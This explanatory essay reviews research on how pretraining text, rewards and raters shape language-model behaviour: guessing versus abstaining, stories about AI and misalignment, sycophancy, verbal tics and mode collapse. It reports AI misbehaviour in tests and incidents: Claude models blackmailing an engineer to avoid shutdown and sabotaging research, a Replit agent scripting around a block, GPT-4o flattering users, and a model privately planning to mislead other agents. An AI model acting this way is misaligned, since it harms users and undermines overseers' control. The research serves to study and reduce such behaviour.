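Knowing more does not seem to make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 got more answers right. In April, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had set a record for accuracy but hallucinated more than other leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of just 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small cannot know many of the answers, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the questions it did not get right.

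The October figures also show how much the scoring matters. Gemini 4 Carbon had a main score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 by six points on AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point per wrong answer. Without that penalty, Opus would win by about six. A developer who cared only about tests without a penalty would have no reason to copy Carbon's caution. But AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index, which gives developers some reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

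### Training a model to decline

To train a model to say "I don't know" at the right moments, researchers first need to find out what it knows. *R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early attempt at this training. Each example paired a question and its correct answer with a statement of whether the model was confident, so that the model would learn to express its own uncertainty instead of a writer's.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) uses invented facts because it is hard to be sure which real facts a model learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining. The researchers wrote several paraphrases of some facts and few or none of others. They trained the model on this text and set "I don't know" as the correct answer to questions about the facts it had seen too rarely.

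Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it lowered hallucination at first and then raised it. One likely reason is that training on confident answers to questions the model cannot answer teaches it to answer anyway.

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure loses some correct answers, because it usually has some partial knowledge. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it declines them all, it avoids about 70 wrong answers but loses about 30 right ones. It would lose fewer right answers if it could tell which ones were right. The 30 right answers may be worth the 70 wrong ones to someone who can easily check them, but they would not be to someone asking about the dose of a medicine.

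Encouraging models to recognise unanswerable questions can make them worse at answerable ones, though the measured effect varies. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) tested a simpler method, a hint in the prompt that the question might have no answer. Models did slightly worse on the answerable questions but recognised so many more of the unanswerable ones that their overall results improved. These were older models, and the method involved no training.

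The results for released models are more recent but harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its predecessor and still got more questions right, so guessing can fall sharply from one model to the next without lowering accuracy. But OpenAI changed many other things at the same time, and the new model's extra knowledge may have made up for correct guesses it no longer made. Measuring how many correct answers are lost to abstention training would require training two versions of the same model, one with it and one without, and counting the questions that only the version without it got right.

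## Did stories about AI teach models to misbehave?

The gaps described so far mostly concern things people seldom write down, such as that they breathe or that they don't know an answer. By contrast, novelists, journalists and safety researchers have written at length about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A computer that does its job until its owners switch it off makes a dull story, so writers probably over-report dangerous AI, much as they over-report plane crashes.

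Turner (2025) warned in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* that accounts of AI with bad goals could make real models more dangerous. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Under the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, training on many such accounts makes a model more likely to pursue bad goals itself. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted developers to test the idea and, if it held up, to change how they train models. He did not ask worried writers to stop publishing. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

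The proposed mechanism follows from next-word prediction. If a prompt opens with "You are an AI assistant" and describes a plan to replace the assistant, a base model continues it in the way such texts usually continue, which depends on what its corpus contains about AIs facing replacement. Post-training changes the model's behaviour in the situations its examples cover, but in other situations the model may fall back on tendencies it learned in pretraining. The hypothesis matters in practice only if text about AI changes those tendencies and the change persists through post-training.

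### Pretraining with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis on models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI. The blocklist excluded any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

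The researchers trained further models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes either a harmful choice or a good one. They take the form of research papers, news articles, science fiction passages or film plot summaries. The researchers also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training.

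To test the models, they used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The harmful option always has some advantage for the AI, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters, and the researchers held them out, meaning that they generated no documents for them. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

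| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, post-trained | Held-out questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
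| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Good examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Among the base models, filtering lowered the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the held-out ones. This is the most direct evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because it concerns real published text. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI, along with documents about software, biology and the military, so the result does not isolate the effect of hostile stories.

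Each question had only two answers, so guessing would produce 50% harmful answers, not far from the unfiltered model's 45%. That model was also the most inclined to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore reflect how well each handled the format.

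Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Adding them late in training raised the rate well above chance on both sets. At every stage, good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and filtering made little further difference once a model had been trained on them.

One possible reason is that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it rejects it. The filtered model had hardly any text about such decisions. Another is that the documents resembled the test. The researchers also tried two sets of stories, one made by rewriting old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind AI companion. These stories worked much less well, and the researchers acknowledge that the other documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the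 questions. The held-out questions show that the models did more than memorise particular situations, but a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk.

### Bad examples that seemed to help

After all the models had the same post-training, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on the article questions shrank from 14 points to four. Post-training raised the rates of harmful answers from the models with good examples, but they still did better than the unfiltered one. On the article questions, the rate rose by four points for the model with good examples throughout and by 14 to 18 points for the two that had them only late. The researchers suggest the rates rose because the safety examples in post-training dealt with users who ask for toxic or dangerous material, not with AI that seeks power.

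After post-training, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining gave harmful answers 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered one. A simple version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Its rate was also the lowest on the held-out questions and when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The researchers cite earlier work in which training on undesirable text made undesirable behaviour easier to remove later. Post-training may work better on a model that has learned to distinguish harmful conduct clearly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models that trained on bad examples only late in the process remained worse than the unfiltered model. The result may also be due to chance, since each model cost about $35,000 to train and the researchers could afford only one run of each.

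Ordinary differences between developers' training methods can matter as much as training on a large amount of text about well-behaved AI. OLMo 3 7B, which trained without these synthetic documents, gave harmful answers to 15% of the article questions after its own post-training, compared with 44% for Llama 2 7B.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Choosing between two written answers is very different from doing something harmful. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers worked as agents in fictional companies, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

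Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the reason that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They considered three explanations:

- **Faulty safety training.** The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- **A side effect of other training.** Blackmail had developed out of training for other purposes, such as improving Claude's abilities.
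- **A gap in safety training.** The safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap between Claude 4's safety training and the blackmail test was largely responsible for the misbehavior. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, while in the test it can send emails and has to decide by itself what to do. They suggest that Claude treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting as an AI in its training text would.

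In a related test, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think another name separates the model from the character that safety training shaped.

The researchers then tried to change the prior itself. They had another model write clearly fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats.

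Training on a larger set that combined stories with other documents about the constitution lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In about 12,000 of the stories, the AI shows what the researchers call good mental health, for example by staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

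The most obvious remedy did surprisingly little. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not done anything harmful. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate fell from 22% to 15%. Other kinds of example conversation did better:

| Training examples | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
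|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, without harmful responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of near-copies, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last kind of example, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the conversations don't much resemble the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. Claude apparently learned more from explanations of why behaviour was correct than from examples of correct behaviour.

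### Was science fiction the source?

These experiments show that stories about AI can change what a model does, even in situations the stories don't describe, but they don't show that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from such stories. They did not remove science fiction from Claude's pretraining corpus and retrain it. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to this, but it was far smaller than Claude, the filter removed nearly all text about AI, and the model was not tested as an agent with tools.

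A remedy can also work without undoing the original cause. Training on responses that discussed ethics reduced misbehaviour to about 3% without any new stories. In a separate OpenAI project, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). If conversations and rewards can also improve behaviour, the success of stories is weak evidence of where the bad behaviour came from.

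The test with different names has a similar weakness. It suggests that Claude's safety training was partly tied to the name "Claude", but it doesn't show what the model draws on without that name. That could be science fiction or thrillers in which people blackmail each other. A commenter on Turner's post raised this problem with an earlier finding that a passage about HAL 9000 strongly influenced what a model wrote. The commenter argued that the next most influential text suggested models learn about self-preservation without fiction about AI.

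On Kutasov and colleagues' account, the blackmail needed both a corpus that made it a likely continuation and post-training that did not cover agents with tools. If Claude's safety training had covered them, the tendency it learned from the corpus might never have shown. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their existing safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster than with the plain chats.

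Some of the misconduct also looks like pursuing an assigned task too far. In one run, the model's stated goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so if it were decommissioned, so it had to use the affair as leverage. A model trained by thousands of rewards to finish its tasks might reason this way, as might a film villain. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, describes a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block. Rewards for completing tasks could explain this behavior without any influence from stories about AI.

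Kutasov and colleagues reply that further reinforcement learning made their models better behaved, so rewards are unlikely to have caused the problem. But the runs they describe used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, whose rewards are the least likely to make a model ruthless. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training on coding or other difficult tasks. The researchers also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards favour cheating.

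### Does the effect survive more post-training?

A more general objection is that pretraining text has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves much more like the assistant it was trained to be than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write online care less about it. The group has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI and one of the sources for the questions in *Alignment Pretraining*.

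Its best evidence is an Anthropic experiment from 2025. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high reward, and the model then cheated more. Even simple post-training on the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' account better than it first appears to, because both sides can accept that post-training prevails in the situations it covers. They disagree about how many important situations it leaves out.

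OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of examples of AI behaving well, another on the same amount of examples of AI behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden any effect of the documents.

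On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In the chat tests, neither the model with good examples nor the one with bad examples did worse than the model with no documents, and the two usually behaved about equally well. The exceptions were blackmail, where the model with good examples behaved better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the model with bad examples did better. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, the documents made no significant difference on average.

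If a pretraining prior shows most where safety training is missing, it should have been easy to find in these models. The weak results therefore count against a strong version of the hypothesis. OpenAI suggests that documents about misaligned AI, whether good or bad, make the subject more prominent to the model, which helps it learn better behaviour later. The same explanation might apply to the small model that improved after training on bad examples. OpenAI also cautions that it tried only one kind of document, and that using more documents or introducing them earlier might have worked better.

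Kutasov and colleagues' improvements did last through reinforcement learning, but their test differed from OpenAI's in at least two ways. Anthropic's documents explained principles and character, while most of OpenAI's described an AI's choice in a particular scenario. Anthropic also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect.

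### One set of examples, two lessons

Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one principle, and the text a model was trained on earlier can influence which one it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two model specs, which are developers' descriptions of how their models should behave. One spec explained a taste for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other by their association with America. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, for example. The copy trained on the price spec came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the other took more pro-American political positions.

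Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. This table gives the average rates of harmful behaviour. The comparison method is fine-tuning on conversations that include the assistant's reasoning about the spec.

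| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The fine-tuning used short conversations without tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. However, the spec had addressed the motive that the test was designed to provoke. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero even without the documents. This matches the idea that a prior matters most where post-training leaves a gap.

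Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which assigns work by qualifications and fairness and never mentions cost, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, a large model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while a model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

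The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. In conversation, the first model's answers still described the charter correctly and favored it, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

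Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even though the tasks remained ambiguous. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

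The documents did help with rules that the fine-tuning left out. Models learned five of the charter's seven rules from fine-tuning examples, and the researchers tested whether they also followed the other two. The larger model followed those two rules 53% of the time with charter documents, compared with 19% without them. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of a clerk applying them.

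Most of these results come from single runs in an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues say that leading developers may have better methods. But the fragility would apply to bad influences as well as good ones. If 2% of later examples can override a large set of documents about following rules, a modest amount of relevant post-training might override what a model has learned from hostile-AI stories. Those stories would then matter mainly in situations that post-training does not cover at all.

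### Text about the people who use AI

Text about the people who use AI, as well as text about AI itself, could make an assistant behave badly. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied what models learned about their users. They wrote four sets of documents based on the same 1,625 uses of AI and changed only the users' usual motive. In the first set, people used chatbots mainly to help others, and in the second, mainly to exploit others. In the third, they pursued their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they were simply finishing a task.

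After training on the documents about exploitative users, Qwen3 32B attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. It became less trusting of people in general, and its answers to other questions received lower ratings for alignment. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, all 15 groups made up of one such model and four ordinary ones used up the resource. In every group, that model had privately planned to mislead the others. When it was replaced with a model trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of the 15 groups kept the resource from running out.

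Training on the bad examples from *Alignment Pretraining* produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour, so the effect of the documents about users did not come simply from an association with misaligned AI. Kumar and colleagues' documents were far more consistent in their message than the web is, and the study does not show that real reports of misuse have made any released model distrustful. Still, the study gives another reason to be cautious about blaming science fiction. AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their own products, and later models may train on those too.

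## Which odd behaviours come from the training procedure?

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless.

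GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often. This time OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI took this clustering as evidence against a general internet trend. If the model had picked up such a trend from newer online text, the word "goblin" should have become more common in all sorts of answers. But the training text could still be a cause. The personality's prompt told the model to be nerdy and playful, and nerdy people may well write about goblins more than others do. A model that had learned this association from its training text would also use the word mostly under that prompt.

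The training records are better evidence. OpenAI compared answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a creature word and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Mentions also increased during this training. An association from pretraining could explain a high rate at the start, but not the increase.

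OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit probably spread further because developers used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples. The reward had made playful answers more likely, some of those mentioned goblins, and the fine-tuning made the word more likely still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

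In March 2026, OpenAI retired Nerdy. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to curb mentions of goblins.

OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward, or explain why the reward favoured creatures. Still, few odd behaviours have such a complete record, from the reward through the training runs to the finished product.

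### A reward for pleasing users

A new reward probably also contributed to a well-known case of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

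A reward signal can lose influence without changing if another signal is added to it. Suppose, with invented scores, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the honest answer. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. It does so whenever users' ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

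The evidence is weaker here than for the goblins, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI does not report testing each one alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. One change was newer data, so recent text could have contributed, but it is hard to see why that would make a model so much more flattering.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model had learned to win users' approval, so this check rewarded sycophancy, just as some tests reward guessing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

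### Why post-trained models repeat themselves

Post-training often makes a model's answers more alike. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied answers, while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer and gave many of the words in that reply a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

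Janus originally named reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause in the essay's title, but corrected the title after learning that OpenAI had not used this method for text-davinci-002. Comparing a model before and after post-training can show that variety fell, but not which part of post-training caused the drop.

Later studies differ on which part of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and training on preference pairs reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training.

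Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. Raters may therefore prefer a typical answer to an unusual one that is just as good. The researchers write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much raters value typicality for its own sake.

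The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far enough above zero to rule out chance.

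Preference training looks for answers with a high reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ makes a difference. Because γ is greater than 1, it increases the lead of whatever was already most likely. This is what happens to four equally good jokes, with invented probabilities:

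| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 3% | under 0.001% |

On this account, training on the corpus makes joke A the model's most likely joke, and preference training then makes it almost the only joke the model tells.

The measurement may overstate α, because the pairs were equal in correctness but not necessarily in clarity or style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective. Some raters may therefore have been marking down clumsy writing. The formula implies that equally good answers stay in the same order of likelihood, but Janus found that text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. Sharpening alone therefore cannot explain how that model changed.

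### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories are a harder case for the theory. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 of them. One of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. These are some of the rates per million words, with the web and post-training figures taken from the data for OLMo 3:

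| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction on the web | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

If these models had learned to write stories that matched the proportions of published fiction, Elias would hardly ever appear. Even in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories containing them rose from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

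Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in the post-training stories, so a model that avoids them might fall back on the few bland stories. They did not test this explanation, and nobody has retrained OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories. They also did not test base models. A name can be rare in fiction overall but still be a base model's most likely choice for a story with no other details. If so, sharpening could explain part of the pattern.

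### Is the variety gone for good?

Much of the lost variety seems to remain in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* takes its title from a way of bringing it out with a prompt. Someone who wants a joke asks for five jokes and the probability of each. If post-training has made one answer dominant, the researchers argue, the dominant answer to this request is a varied set. They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five without probabilities. The scores below measure how much the answers differ in meaning, from 0 to 100:

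| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a poem | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Writing a story | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Writing a joke | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain, especially for jokes, came from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that also asking for probabilities did no better than asking for all the answers alone, and sometimes did worse. Neither prompt contains new jokes, so the model must already have been able to write them.

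Skobelev and colleagues show that training need not leave a model with too little variety in its answers. They measured how likely two answers to the same question were to match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four post-trained models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two programs were, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, the ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems, from both above and below.

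Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, moves a model towards the proportions found in its examples, so a large and varied set of human answers can restore variety. Preference training moves a model towards the answers raters prefer, so more ratings of the same kind would not remove the effect of the raters' taste for the familiar.

### Why models delve

Raters' tastes may also explain why chatbots overuse certain words. In their 2024 study of "delve", Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscore", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They then checked the kinds of text that ChatGPT had probably trained on, such as Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts, and found the words were far rarer in all of them than in ChatGPT's writing.

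Some people had suggested that "delve" came from Nigerian English, through raters AI companies hired in Africa. Juzek and Ward checked samples from many varieties of English and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any of them, though the samples were small.

Base models provide more direct evidence. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had them write the rest. These are the rates per million words for some of the words that increased most:

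| Word | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |

The post-trained version used "nuanced" over 8,000% more often than the base version. The exact percentage means little because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but the direction is clear. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base version, it also used 813 more often than the authors did in their own second halves.

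The base version had learned from the same web text and did not overuse these words, so the cause must lie in post-training. To see whether human feedback could be responsible, the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts written by Llama, one of which contained more of the suspect words. The participants came from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 choices that remained after the researchers excluded careless answers.

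This preference is too slight to notice in daily life, but training can enlarge it. Preference training usually assumes that the odds of a rater choosing one text over another equal exp(d), where d is the difference between the two texts' rewards. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 correspond to a d of about 0.096. By the same reasoning that produced the formula for γ, training multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of text by exp(d/β). This factor is 2.6 if β is 0.1 and about 120 if β is 0.02.

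The experiment shows that raters could have caused the overuse, but not that Meta's raters did. The wording of the example conversations also used in Llama's post-training could have had the same effect. An earlier version of the experiment, in the 2024 study, was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

Without a base model for comparison, the cause of such habits remains a guess. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that models' frequent use of "not X but Y" sentences comes from both the advertising copy that fills the web and the raters who reward emphatic writing. It describes the raters as probably decisive, but states that its data cannot settle the matter. For em dashes, Freeburg relies instead on the differences between developers, whose models presumably share much of their web text. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument about the clustering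 of goblins.

### Common ciphers and rare ones

The prediction objective shapes a model from the start of training, before rewards and raters come in, and it can affect tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, using simple puzzles that have one right answer.

One of the puzzles was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People online often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and riddle answers. A shift of 12 is no harder but is less than a hundredth as common in web text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages with every shift from 1 to 25. It got at least half of them right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in the C4 corpus, and fewer than 3% with any other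 shift.

The answer mattered too, even when the method stayed the same. GPT-4 was better at decoding a message if the result was an ordinary sentence than if it was a string of jumbled words. Similar differences appeared in other tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
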